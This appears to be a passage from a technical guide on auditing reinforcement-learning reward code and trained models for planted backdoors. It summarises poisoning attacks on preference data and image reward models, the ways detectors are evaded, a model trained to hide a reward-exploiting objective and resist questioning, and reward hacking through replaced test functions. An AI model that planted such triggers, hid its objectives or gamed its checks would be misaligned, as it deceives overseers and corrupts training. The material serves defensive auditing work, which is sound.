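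A policy can also learn a preference without acting on it much. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested DPO, a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, two models learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but the attack succeeded on only 30% of new questions for one model and 7% for the other. An audit should therefore report the damage to the reward model and to the policy separately.

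### Anger as a trigger

A fixed trigger word is easy to search for once someone suspects it. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) planted a trigger with no fixed wording. Their backdoored models are meant to give harmful answers when a user makes a violent request and expresses anger, however the user words the anger.

They had a language model write more than 5,000 angry messages on many topics. They converted the messages to vectors, grouped similar ones and took the most central message from each group. To make the poisoned comparisons, they attached these central messages to violent requests and flipped the labels. The central messages cover the range of angry language better than a random selection would, so the reward model is more likely to react to angry messages it has never seen.

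The main experiments used DPO. With 10% of the data poisoned, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers to 85.6% of violent requests accompanied by new angry messages, compared with 51.2% for a model poisoned with "SUDO" alone. At 1% the figures were 71.7% and 47.8%. Harmful answers to normal inputs were about equally common under both attacks. Dutta and colleagues also used PPO with a reward model, and a smaller Llama model then gave harmful answers 65.5% of the time at 1% poisoning and 75.4% at 10%. The attack therefore still worked when a reward model was trained first, though it was modestly less effective in these tests.

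### Honest labels on altered pictures

The attacks above require someone to supply a wrong label. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes BadReward, an attack on text-to-image models that needs no wrong labels. The attacker slightly changes an ordinary picture so that it looks almost the same to a person, but the reward model's image encoder represents it much like a picture with a feature the attacker wants, such as eyeglasses. The attacker then submits it beside a visibly worse picture, and an honest rater prefers the altered one. In a small blind study, raters chose the altered picture in 91.67% of pairs and flagged 0.83% as anomalous.

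Duan and colleagues poisoned 2% of the comparisons. When the request contained the word "old", the untampered reward models scored pictures with eyeglasses higher in 51% and 54% of pairs, while the poisoned models did so in 90% and 89%. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, was then trained against a poisoned reward with a form of GRPO. The share of its pictures for such requests that contained eyeglasses rose from 7.8% to 87.5%.

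An attack with another target, cats in an anime style, corrupted the reward models almost as badly. They scored the anime picture higher in 91% and 88% of pairs, yet the same generator produced anime cats in only 1.95% of cases after training. It had produced none in 256 attempts before the attack, so training had almost nothing to reinforce. An older generator, SDXL, produced them in 3.91% of cases beforehand and 53.13% afterwards. Whether a poisoned reward model does harm therefore depends partly on the policy a team trains with it.

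### Auditing the preference data

If the team still has the comparisons used to train the reward model, the auditor should start by checking each label against a second reward model trained on other, trusted data. Suppose the second model disagrees with 27% of honest labels. Among 212 honestly labeled comparisons that share a word, it should disagree with about 57. If someone has flipped all 212 labels, it should disagree with about 155, which is roughly 15 standard errors higher. The auditor can run this count for every word in the data without knowing the trigger in advance, but the trigger must be a feature that the auditor thinks to count.

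The count fails against *GREAT* because each angry message appears only two to four times in the poisoned data. Grouping the questions by emotion might work, but the auditor would have to think of doing that. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-5.2 look for the poisoned examples, giving it three different levels of information about the triggers. It found more of the examples, with fewer false alarms, when told that the triggers were emotional, and did best when also told their linguistic features.

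The count also fails against BadReward, whose labels are correct. Duan and colleagues tried six statistical detectors on the pictures and rewards. The best caught 23.8% of poisoned pairs while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. At those rates, filtering a set of 10,000 pairs, 200 of them poisoned, would remove about 48 poisoned pairs and 490 clean ones. Poisoned pairs would still make up 1.6% of the remaining set. In a related test where the attacker set the labels, 1.5% was enough to shift rewards strongly.

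Flipping preference labels can also do targeted damage without a trigger. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) scored each comparison by how strongly it taught a reward model to prefer safe answers, then flipped the highest-scoring ones. Flipping 0.5% of the comparisons cut a small reward model's safety score from 92.3 to 83.1, while its score on ordinary chat barely changed. Flipping a random 5% gave a safety score of 92.8.

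The same scoring can help an auditor. Flipping a pair reverses the sign of its score, so the most damaging flips should rank last if the auditor computes the scores with an untampered model. Shi and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked 4% of the original data and raised the safety score to 94.2. They did not try this on the poisoned data, which would have been a more useful test for an audit.

### Scoring pairs with and without a suspected trigger

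The most direct test of a finished reward model is to insert a candidate trigger into questions for which the model ranks a pair of answers correctly, then score both answers again. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applied this test to the model that Rando and Tramèr poisoned at a 10% rate. Inserting "SUDO" reversed 92.5% of correct preferences on a safety dataset and 96.9% on a set of factual questions.

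A reversed preference does not by itself prove that someone planted a trigger. In the same study, a program that searched for harmful paraphrases reversed 41% of the correct preferences of a reward model with no known backdoor. The auditor should therefore compare each candidate trigger with random strings of similar length inserted in the same place, and look for a candidate that reverses far more preferences than the random strings do.

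If the trigger is unknown, the auditor has to guess it. Trying 30,000 single words on 20 pairs each requires computing 1.2 million scores, which takes a little over three hours at 100 scores a second. That would probably find "SUDO", but there are far too many possible phrases to try them all. If the preference data are still available, the words and phrases in them are the best candidates. For a trigger like an angry tone, the auditor can write several dozen messages in each of many tones and average the results by tone. Using more pairs doesn't help if none of the candidates resembles the trigger.

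### Comparing two reward models

A second, independently trained reward model can serve as the reference implementation, but it is a much weaker reference than a second copy of reward.py because reward models often disagree even when neither has a backdoor. If two models each rank 75% of pairs correctly and their errors are independent, they disagree on 37.5% of pairs, or 3,750 in 10,000. If 50 of the 10,000 pairs contain a trigger that fully reverses one model's rankings, the expected number of disagreements rises by only about 12.

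The total number of disagreements is therefore useless for finding a rare trigger, and the auditor has to look for groups of questions where disagreements are concentrated. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, but some of the compared questions must contain it. The questions and answers logged during reinforcement learning are a good source, because the policy is unlikely to have learned to react to a trigger that never appeared in them. A comparison on a public test set will normally miss the trigger.

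The second model also has to be independent. Baumgärtner and colleagues point out that teams commonly train on public preference datasets, so two reward models from different teams may share the same poisoned comparisons. Even a clean model may not be enough to identify poisoned data. When Duan and colleagues used one to look for BadReward pairs, it caught at most 8.6% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of clean pairs. But the clean and poisoned models differed clearly once the researchers knew which requests and pictures to compare, as the eyeglasses example shows.

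Comparing parameters has a similar limitation. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find unknown triggers in five poisoned language models. The two best teams looked for words whose internal representations differed unusually between the models. This worked well, and one team recovered a trigger exactly, but an auditor rarely has several sibling models with different triggers to compare.

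### Inspecting internal features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once, so that people can interpret that activity more easily. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* applied this technique to four reward models, including the poisoned one. The study changed inputs by paraphrasing answers, by adding phrases such as a warning that an answer might be harmful, and, for the poisoned model, by inserting "SUDO".

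For each pair, they measured how much each of 16,384 features differed between the two answers. They then trained a small classifier on these differences to distinguish ordinary pairs from those in which the change had reversed the preference. On the safety dataset, it recognised triggered pairs with 92.7% accuracy. A classifier of the same design that used the model's raw internal activity reached 54.3%, little better than chance.

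The result shows that the features contain a clear trace of the backdoor, but not that the method can find an unknown one. The classifier learned from examples with the real trigger, and a plain text search for "SUDO" would have identified every triggered input. On variants absent from the training data, accuracy fell from 93.9% to 83.1% for new added phrases and from 94.6% to 72.5% for paraphrases by a different language model. These tests did not include a new backdoor trigger.

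An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can look for features that respond strongly to a few questions and reverse the reward model's ranking of answers when active. Shi and colleagues' method, which ranks features by their average difference between preferred and rejected answers, doesn't require knowing the trigger either, but a feature that is active in 0.5% of the data barely affects an average. If no question in the sample contains the trigger, the features that respond to it may never become active.

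The researchers also tried to repair the poisoned model by suppressing the 200 features whose activity rose most when the trigger was present. This restored 95.1% of the reversed preferences on the safety dataset and kept 95.6% of the ordinary ones correct. Suppressing 200 random features restored only 14.1%. A second method, which learned a correction to add to each reward, restored 21.3% on the safety dataset and 91.5% on the factual questions.

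Both repairs need examples of the trigger, and the researchers leave their use during policy training to future work. Suppression can also reduce a reward model's general performance. When the researchers used it against paraphrases in a reward model based on Qwen, the model's score on a general benchmark fell from 83.0 to 59.6. If a team has preference data that it trusts, training a new reward model is safer.

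## Checking the trained agent and the training records

After training, an auditor can examine the records of the run and the trained policy. The auditor should start with the records if the team kept them, because they contain the inputs on which a hidden condition changed the reward. An auditor who has only the policy has to search for those inputs.

### Rewards and the inputs that produced them

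A list of rewards without their inputs shows little more than the training curve. For the coding verifier, each record should contain the problem, the full answer, its reward, its weight in the update, the training step, the time, the machine, and the hashes of reward.py and runtests. At four kilobytes each, the 64,000 records from one pass over the problems take about 256 megabytes. For a simulator, a random seed and a list of actions are enough if replaying them reproduces the episode exactly.

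When the reference implementation is quick, the auditor can rescore every record. When each check takes an hour of simulation or a person's judgement, the auditor has to pick a sample. Average rewards by group can guide the choice, for example if the 8,000 problems came from four suppliers and a hidden condition passes many wrong answers to supplier D's problems.

| Supplier | Answers | Average logged reward | Average correct reward |
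|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24,000 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| B | 22,400 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| C | 16,320 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| D | 1,280 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| All | 64,000 | 0.606 | 0.599 |

The overall average is only 0.007 too high, too little to notice among the ordinary fluctuations of training. Supplier D's average is far above the other suppliers' averages. D's problems may be easier, so the auditor has to rescore some of the answers to find out. About 35% of D's answers are false passes, so a random sample of ten has a 99% chance of including at least one, compared with 7% for ten answers drawn from the whole log.

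The auditor should group the records by everything the reward code can read, such as the machine, the date and the answer's length, and by everything the agent can observe. Among 1,000 groups, about three will have an average reward more than three standard errors from the expected value by chance alone, so the auditor should rescore any group with an unusual average before treating it as a finding.

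A group of mazes can also have a normal average reward even when the agent behaves wrongly in them. Suppose the agent reaches the exit in 95% of ordinary mazes but, because of the hidden condition, has learned to enter the pit in 95% of mazes with a blue tile. Its average reward is 0.95 in both groups. To tell them apart, the auditor needs a result that the reward code did not compute, such as the agent's final position.

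For the same reason, someone should read or watch a sample of the cases that earned high rewards. With GRPO, it is best to start with answers that were the only one in their group to pass, since a false pass there has the largest weight in the update. Statistics on the log cannot replace this reading because, as Moya and colleagues proved, a log that contains only the verifier's verdicts cannot show whether those verdicts were right.

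### Looking for a backdoor in the parameters

If the records are missing, the auditor has to work from the trained network. Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor in its parameters without running it. The analyst collects networks that are known to be clean or backdoored, computes features of their parameters, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The features can be simple statistics, such as the largest value in each layer, or the parameters themselves. In the simplest version that Reese and colleagues describe in the TrojAI report, the estimated probability of a backdoor is

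$$\hat y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot \theta + b)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the list of the network's parameters, and the classifier learns the weights $w$ and the constant $b$.

Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, so the same position in $\theta$ can have a different role in each network. Sorting the parameters within each layer removes this problem but discards information about position. For digit classifiers trained from random starting values, sorting raised the detection score from 0.54 to 0.87. For one group of image models whose positions already matched, sorting lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80.

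These scores are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The simple classifier reached 1.00 on agents from LavaWorld and 0.89 on agents from Randomized LavaWorld.

The classifier learned from more than 200 example agents in each case. An auditor with a single robot controller would have to train a similar collection, using triggers the auditor chose. That is feasible for a small maze agent but not for a large language model. The method also works less well as networks grow, and a network much larger than its task requires has more room to hide a backdoor.

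### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion runs the network and searches for an input change that produces the suspected behaviour. For a suspected action $a^*$, a typical search looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log \pi(a^* \mid x_i + \delta) + \lambda \lVert \delta \rVert,$$

where $\pi$ gives the policy's probability for an action and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are ordinary inputs. The first part rewards a change that makes the action likely on all of them, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the change small. The analyst repeats the search for each possible action. If one small change produces the same harmful action almost everywhere, it may be the trigger or something close to it.

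Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach. One team's version reached an AUC of 1.00 on both lava environments. But the method relies on the trigger being small and consistent, and it can fail if several triggers cause the same behaviour or if the trigger looks like ordinary data. It can also be slow. On models that locate objects in images, some existing scanners took 50 hours per model on average, although a specialised version cut this to a few hundred seconds.

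Some small input changes also cause bad behaviour in ordinary models, so finding one does not prove that somebody planted a backdoor. The evidence is stronger if the reconstructed pattern matches a condition in the reward code.

### TrojAI's detection scores

TrojAI's evaluators later analysed the best detectors from three of its reinforcement learning rounds. The detectors used various methods, including the two above.

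| Environment | Agents | Detectors | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld | 296 | 19 | 0.989 |
| Memory task with coloured walls | 48 | 17 | 0.947 |
| Wheeled robot | 80 | 8 | 0.950 |

The averages exclude every detector that missed a quality threshold, so an auditor shouldn't expect the same accuracy from any given detector. The detectors were also less accurate on better agents. In the memory task, they correctly classified 95% of agents whose average clean reward was below 0.915, and 85% of agents whose reward was higher. Only 5 of the 17 detectors correctly classified one agent whose trigger was a particular pattern of wall colours.

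The most worrying result for a reward audit comes from a test of four detectors on language models. All four had perfect scores on models whose backdoors worked at least 95% of the time, but on a second set with less reliable backdoors, the worst detector did about as well as guessing. Altered rewards often produce unreliable backdoors, as they did in most of the tampered Randomized LavaWorld runs. A detector that scores near 1 on reliable backdoors may therefore miss the unreliable ones that a hidden reward condition usually produces. In a later language model round, no detector reached an AUC of 0.6.

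Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem. They scored repairs by fidelity, which multiplies the share of the backdoor's success that a repair removes by the share of ordinary accuracy that it keeps. A repair that cuts the success rate from 98% to 10% and keeps 95% of the accuracy would have a fidelity of $0.898 \times 0.95$, or about 0.85, but the trigger would still work one time in ten. The best language-model entry on the leaderboard they reproduce scored only about 0.52.

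### An opponent that searches for the trigger

In a two-player game, the trigger can be a series of moves by the other player, which is hard to find by altering single observations. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) used reinforcement learning to find it, freezing the suspect agent and training an opponent whose reward was the negative of the suspect's. The opponent acted for 10 or 40 steps, depending on the game, then stood still for 50 more. If the suspect's reward collapsed or the suspect fell over during that time, the opponent had probably found a trigger.

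The researchers tested the method on 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each game and body type, and it classified all of them correctly. A single attempt found only about 80% of the backdoors in three of the four games, but three or more attempts with different random starting conditions found them all. The researchers then retrained the agents on corrected versions of the failed episodes, which raised their win rates against the trigger by at least 3% more than an earlier repair method did.

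The search works because these backdoors make an agent lose badly. It would probably miss a backdoor that steers an agent towards a slightly worse route. It can also fail if the auditor scores the suspect with the team's own reward function. If that function contains the hidden condition, the planted behaviour earns a high reward, so the opponent learns to avoid the trigger. The auditor should therefore use the reference implementation.

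TrojAI's reinforcement learning rounds, which began the same year, concentrated on agents acting alone. The later *BehaviorGuard* defends agents while they run.

### Matching a clean model to a suspect one

A language model accepts so many possible inputs that searching directly for the trigger is often hopeless. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) instead looked for topics on which a suspect model's activations differ from a clean model's. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input.

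1. The auditor chooses a public model that is assumed to be clean, called the anchor.
2. The auditor trains the anchor on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not the hidden behaviour.
3. The auditor gives both models a wider set of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

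One of their two measures of the difference for a prompt $x$ is

$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \left(1 - \frac{h_l^{r}(x) \cdot h_l^{s}(x)}{\lVert h_l^{r}(x)\rVert \, \lVert h_l^{s}(x)\rVert}\right),$$

where $h_l^{r}$ and $h_l^{s}$ are the activations of the matched anchor and the suspect at layer $l$. Each term is 0 if the two point in the same direction.

In one test, the suspect model produced a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6 standard deviations above normal, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7. An auditor can therefore use these scores to get close to a trigger without entering it.

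The researchers tested 12 suspect models using 518 groups of ten prompts each. The table gives a ranking score for seven of the models, which is 1 if the groups related to the hidden behaviour come first.

| Hidden behaviour | Suspect model | Ranking score | Score of a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter backdoor | Qwen2.5 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| "Sleeper agent" with a fixed text trigger | Third-party model | 0.40 | 0.17 |
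| Harmful answers after a fixed suffix | Llama 2 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Deliberately poor test results | Gemma 2 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Reward hacking on coding tasks | OLMo 3 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Political censorship | Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Political censorship | DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The perfect score for reward hacking is weaker evidence than it looks. Only one of the 518 groups was relevant, and it concerned automated grading, the focus of almost all the model's extra training. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have detected this training in general rather than a tendency to cheat. They had also deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. A trigger that is a fixed string of random characters has no related topics, so the method isn't expected to find it from ordinary prompts.

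They also tried to evade their own detector by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. The backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%, and the Harry Potter group dropped from first on the auditor's list to between 9th and 86th. They take this as a sign that evasion ruins the backdoor, but an attacker might accept one that works about half the time and ranks 31st. All the suspect models had seven to nine billion parameters, so the method's performance on much larger models is unknown.

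In a reward audit, the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning is a natural anchor, since the suspect reward had not yet affected it. Comparing the trained agent with this checkpoint would not reveal a backdoor that the checkpoint already had, because both models would have it.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

A 2025 experiment at the AI company Anthropic tested human auditors rather than a single method. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in reward models. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 such errors, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the errors and trained it to hide this objective. The model also exploited the other five errors, without having been rewarded for doing so.

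Four teams that knew nothing about this training had to find out what was wrong with the model. Three received its parameters and training data, including about 10,000 answers from the top-scoring quarter of its reinforcement learning episodes. The fourth could only send the model questions.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parameters, data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | Yes |
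| 2 | Parameters, data, sparse autoencoders | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Parameters and data | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Questions only | More than 70 | No |

Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which sparse autoencoder features became active. One of these features led the team to the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of the 4.5 million texts in the pretraining data. Team 2 first collected strange behaviours, such as film recommendations at the end of unrelated answers, then found the same documents through the features that were active during those behaviours.

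Team 3 wrote the opening words of the model's reply as if the model were making private notes about what not to mention. Among hundreds of continuations, the team noticed references to reward models and to an Oxford study. A search for those words would have uncovered the documents, but the team found them slightly sooner by searching for an invented name from one of the high-reward answers. By luck, the same name also appeared in the documents.

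Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the odd behaviours and never found their common cause. Without the data, the team could not rule out that someone had trained each behaviour separately.

All three successful teams finished by reading training data, which is a strong reason to keep it. The evidence comparing tools is much weaker because there were only four teams, which differed in size and experience. Marks and colleagues later found that a simple search by meaning could have replaced Team 1's use of autoencoder features. They also warn that the documents stated the secret outright, which made the task easier than a real audit might be. The model's objective also affected ordinary answers throughout, unlike a dormant backdoor.

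Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, using DPO instead of reinforcement learning, and released the model and its data for other auditors to practise on. After training to resist questioning, their model almost never revealed its objective, even when an automated questioner had been given the objective beforehand. Two indirect questioning techniques that had worked in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts on the original model essentially failed on this one.

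A standard sparse autoencoder that had never processed the invented documents still had a feature that activated whenever the model exploited one of the errors. The feature also responds to chemistry and technology in the original Llama model, so an auditor could easily have dismissed it. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an auditing game and don't know whether the feature would have helped a team find the objective.

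### Retraining with an independent reward

The strongest check on a suspected reward function is to train new agents with the reference implementation and compare their behaviour with that of the original agent. The data, starting model and all other settings should stay the same. If a suspicious behaviour disappears in the new agents, the original reward probably caused it. If it remains, the cause is more likely to be the data, the simulator or the starting model. A tampered rollout buffer would carry over into the new runs, so the auditor should use a clean copy.

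The auditor should compare the agents on the logged training inputs, grouped as before, and on any candidate triggers from the searches above. A random test set may not contain the trigger, so comparing the agents on it could miss the backdoor.

Two training runs produce different agents even when nobody has tampered with either. Reese and colleagues observed that networks trained from different random starting values end up with very different parameters, while models fine-tuned from a common source stay similar. Comparing parameters is therefore of little use for agents trained from scratch. Their behaviour also varies, and the auditor needs several new runs to measure by how much.

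Suppose the original maze agent enters the pit in 9% of mazes with a blue tile, while five agents retrained with the reference reward do so in 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6%. The new runs have a mean $\bar y$ of 4% and a standard deviation $s$ of 1.58 points. The test statistic for one further run with the result $y$ is

$$t = \frac{y - \bar y}{s\sqrt{1 + 1/n}} = \frac{9-4}{1.58\sqrt{1.2}} \approx 2.9.$$

With only five runs for comparison, a sixth run without a backdoor would differ from their mean by at least this much about one time in 20. An auditor who compared 100 groups of mazes would expect about five such differences by chance. If the original agent entered the pit in 90% of these mazes, the auditor would not need this calculation.

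The auditor may also want to repeat the original training with the suspect reward to see whether the behaviour returns. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that the reward is clean. When a tampered reward produces a reliable backdoor in 13.4% of runs, as in Randomized LavaWorld, five repetitions have only a 51% chance of producing at least one reliable backdoor.

Five runs with the reference reward and five with the suspect one take ten times as much compute as the original training, which is practical for a maze agent but rarely for a large language model. A test that needs less compute starts from a saved checkpoint and trains two short branches, one with each reward, on inputs from the suspicious groups. In the access-control experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, 150 steps were enough for a model trained with a faulty verifier to diverge clearly from one trained with the exact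 verifier. A short branch can miss an effect that builds up slowly. It also has to start before the behaviour formed, because a later checkpoint may keep the behaviour under either reward.

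## Judging a finding and stating what the audit cannot rule out

An auditor who finds a strange condition in reward or metric code can often work out what it does in an afternoon, but it is harder to tell whether somebody planted it. The condition needs to be repaired either way, but if it was planted, everything else the same account changed is also in doubt.

### Bug or backdoor

Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* describes a change that a developer noticed in a copy of the Linux source code in November 2003. The change lacked the usual pointer to a record of approval. It looked like an error check in a function called `wait4`, but it contained `= 0` where a programmer would normally write `== 0`. In C, `==` compares two values and `=` assigns one, so the line set the calling program's user ID to 0, which belongs to the administrator. Any program that called the function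 with a certain invalid combination of options would have gained full control of the machine.

The attempt was clearly deliberate, though the code alone could pass for an accident because programmers often mistype `==` as `=`. As InfoQ's *Linux Backdoor* (2013) points out, there is no reason for `wait4` to deal with user IDs. The change was also missing from the primary repository, so someone had apparently broken into the server that held the copy. Nobody ever identified the intruder.

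The same kinds of evidence help the auditor judge the line `# checked`, which made the toy verifier pass any program. The auditor can start by checking the change history for who added the condition, who approved it, and what else that account changed in the same weeks. A matching change elsewhere, such as a batch of training problems that ask for this comment, is especially suspicious. A clean history is weak evidence of innocence. According to *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), the record of a government meeting on software supply chains, the attackers behind the xz backdoor spent years earning trust before they planted it.

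The next clue to intent is whether an innocent purpose explains the code. A leftover debugging switch would explain a comment that forces a pass, but not why the programmer hid the effect behind a variable called `pending`. Specificity is another clue, since an exception handler that returns 1 is a common mistake, but a condition that needs a particular comment and a particular supplier's problems is hard to write by accident. Benefit is the weakest of these clues, because even an accidental bug that favours one of ten candidates benefits somebody.

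Rough numbers can show which evidence is worth collecting. Suppose one in 100 strange conditions is deliberate, and a missing approval record is 50 times as common for deliberate conditions as for accidental ones. A missing record then raises the odds that a condition is deliberate from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of about 34%. If the condition also lacks a plausible purpose, and that is ten times as common for deliberate conditions, the probability rises to about 83%. These ratios are invented, and the calculation treats the two clues as independent, so the result cannot settle whether a condition is deliberate.

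The Linux case suggests that intent can be inferred from more than what a change does, since the missing approval record was evidence too. Participants at an industry meeting, recorded in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), were more pessimistic and thought that what a change does is the only evidence of intent. A participant in *S3C2 Summit 2024-08* (2025) made the more useful point that attackers disguise malicious code as common errors, so ruling out those errors makes intent easier to see. For example, if a team's tools reject every exception handler that returns a reward, nobody can later call one an oversight.

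### Three cases without a saboteur

Behaviour seldom settles the question, because ordinary training can produce results that look like sabotage.

In 2019, OpenAI researchers trained a language model to write text that people rated highly. The training reward was roughly

$$R = r - \beta D,$$

where $r$ came from a reward model trained on the ratings, $D$ measured how far the text had drifted from the original model's natural language, and $\beta$ set the weight of that penalty. One night a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole expression would also have rewarded drift, and the model would probably have produced gibberish. But as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) recounts, the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. In effect, training maximised $-r - \beta D$, so the model wrote fluent text that people would rate as badly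 as possible.

The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. Because the sign of the reward was reversed, the model soon wrote only such text, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. Someone who saw only the model could reasonably have suspected a saboteur, because the behaviour was coherent and offensive and matched a rule in the raters' instructions.

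In the second case, researchers deliberately left a loophole open to imitate a plausible mistake. They used GRPO to train Qwen 3 4B, a small language model, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. A function called `run_tests()` checked each answer, but an answer could replace it by defining its own function with the same name. The prompt mentioned the function's name but didn't explain that it could be replaced.

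Before training, the model exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of answers. With 16 answers to each problem, about one group in 70 would contain an attempt. That was enough for the model to discover the loophole after about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, 79% of its answers to test problems passed only because they had replaced the tests, and another 14% were correct but also replaced the tests. A model trained without the loophole did this in about 0% of answers. A saboteur who left the same loophole open would have produced the same model, so no test of the model could show whether someone had left it open on purpose.

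The "natural trojans" in the TrojAI programme arose without any flaw in the training code. Reese and colleagues partly abandoned the term in favour of "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" implies intent. In nine of the twelve rounds they examined, at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly flagged 4 to 14% of the clean models. Reese and colleagues also trained an image classifier on untampered satellite pictures. Its error rate on military facilities differed by more than 14 standard errors for pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. This was the largest difference they found in a search of several hundred time windows, but chance would not produce one that large. An auditor who found this pattern could easily mistake it for a planted time trigger.

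A very reliable trigger is some evidence that it was planted. When Reese and colleagues searched for small patches that would make clean traffic-sign classifiers fail, none worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers nearly always worked. Altered rewards often produce unreliable backdoors, however, so low reliability proves little.

### What to do after a finding

The auditor should preserve the evidence before anyone makes repairs, and should treat the condition as deliberate until the evidence is secured. The team should copy the training machine's memory, if the machine is still running, then the disks, the logs of rewards and approvals, and every checkpoint, including those rejected because of their metric scores. It should store the copies where the suspected accounts cannot access them.

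The team should next find every training run and every selection that used the code. It should search by file hash, not by version name, and may have to go back years. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (Forsgren, 2021), a report from GitHub, estimated that a software vulnerability typically goes unnoticed for 218 weeks, though the method probably overstates the delay. The team should also list models that started from an affected model or learned from its answers, and configurations chosen with an affected metric.

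Rescoring the logs then shows which of these runs the condition affected directly. A run without any changed rewards may still have started from an affected checkpoint.

The repair is usually short. A second person should review it, and the trigger should become a permanent test. The repaired code must also agree with the reference implementation on all the saved answers.

After repairing a metric, a team can rescore every candidate's saved answers and rank the candidates again, which takes little computing. If the same candidate wins, the choice stands. But if the old metric stopped a run early or guided population-based training, the candidates that a correct metric would have favoured may never have existed, and the team has to repeat the search.

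After repairing a reward function, the team usually needs to retrain, ideally from a checkpoint saved before the condition entered the code. The team then audits the new run from the beginning and looks for other conditions from the same source, since someone who planted one may have planted more.

### Why a repaired verifier does not repair a model

Repairing reward.py changes future rewards but not the parameters of existing models. Further training with the repaired code can remove a backdoor only if the trigger appears in that training, and even then the model may learn very little from it under GRPO.

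Suppose a triggered question leads the model to the planted behaviour in 98% of its answers. The repaired verifier gives those answers 0 and the rest 1. In a group of eight answers, the chance that all eight show the planted behaviour is $0.98^8$, or about 85%. GRPO gets no training signal from such a group because all its rewards are equal, so further training corrects a more reliable backdoor less often.

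Removing the bad answers from the data may also be less effective than penalising them. In the Leetcode experiment, the researchers tried both methods during training, with a perfect detector of successful exploits. Penalising the exploits kept the exploit rate at about 0%. Excluding them from the updates let the rate rise slowly to 0.9%, because unsuccessful attempts remained in the data and became more common.

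### Rice's theorem and small programs

Even a careful audit has mathematical limits. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. His result applies to the property "never passes a wrong answer", which only some programs have.

No tool can correctly tell, for every verifier, whether it passes a wrong answer. Suppose we add a branch to a correct verifier that runs some other program $Q$ for as many steps as the answer has characters, and returns 1 if $Q$ has finished by then. The modified verifier always produces a result, and it passes some wrong answer exactly when $Q$ eventually stops. A tool that could tell every faulty verifier from a correct one could therefore tell whether any given program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved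 impossible.

The theorem concerns all programs at once and does not prevent anyone from checking a particular one. The example also needs answers of unlimited length. If the team caps answers at 4,000 characters, a tool has to follow $Q$ for at most 4,000 steps.

Keeping reward code small and restricted avoids much of the problem. A team can require a fixed limit on every loop and ban `eval` and all imports except the test runner. For the repaired toy verifier, a solver can treat the number of failed tests as an unknown and prove that the reward is 1 exactly when that number is 0. The proof covers every possible comment, including those that no test would try. The auditor can reject any code that the solver cannot handle and ask for a simpler version. Some honest code will fail this check, but fifty lines take little time to rewrite.

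The proof covers only the code around the test runner. The runner needs its own check, and neither the proof nor that check shows that the tests catch every wrong program.

### Thompson's compiler

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) described a C compiler, a program that turns source code into machine code, with two hidden additions. The first recognised the Unix login program and made it accept a password known to Thompson. The second recognised the compiler's own source code and inserted both additions into the new compiler. Thompson could then delete the additions from the source, and the altered compiler would still insert them into each new compiler it built. He concluded that no amount of reading source code protects a user from untrusted code.

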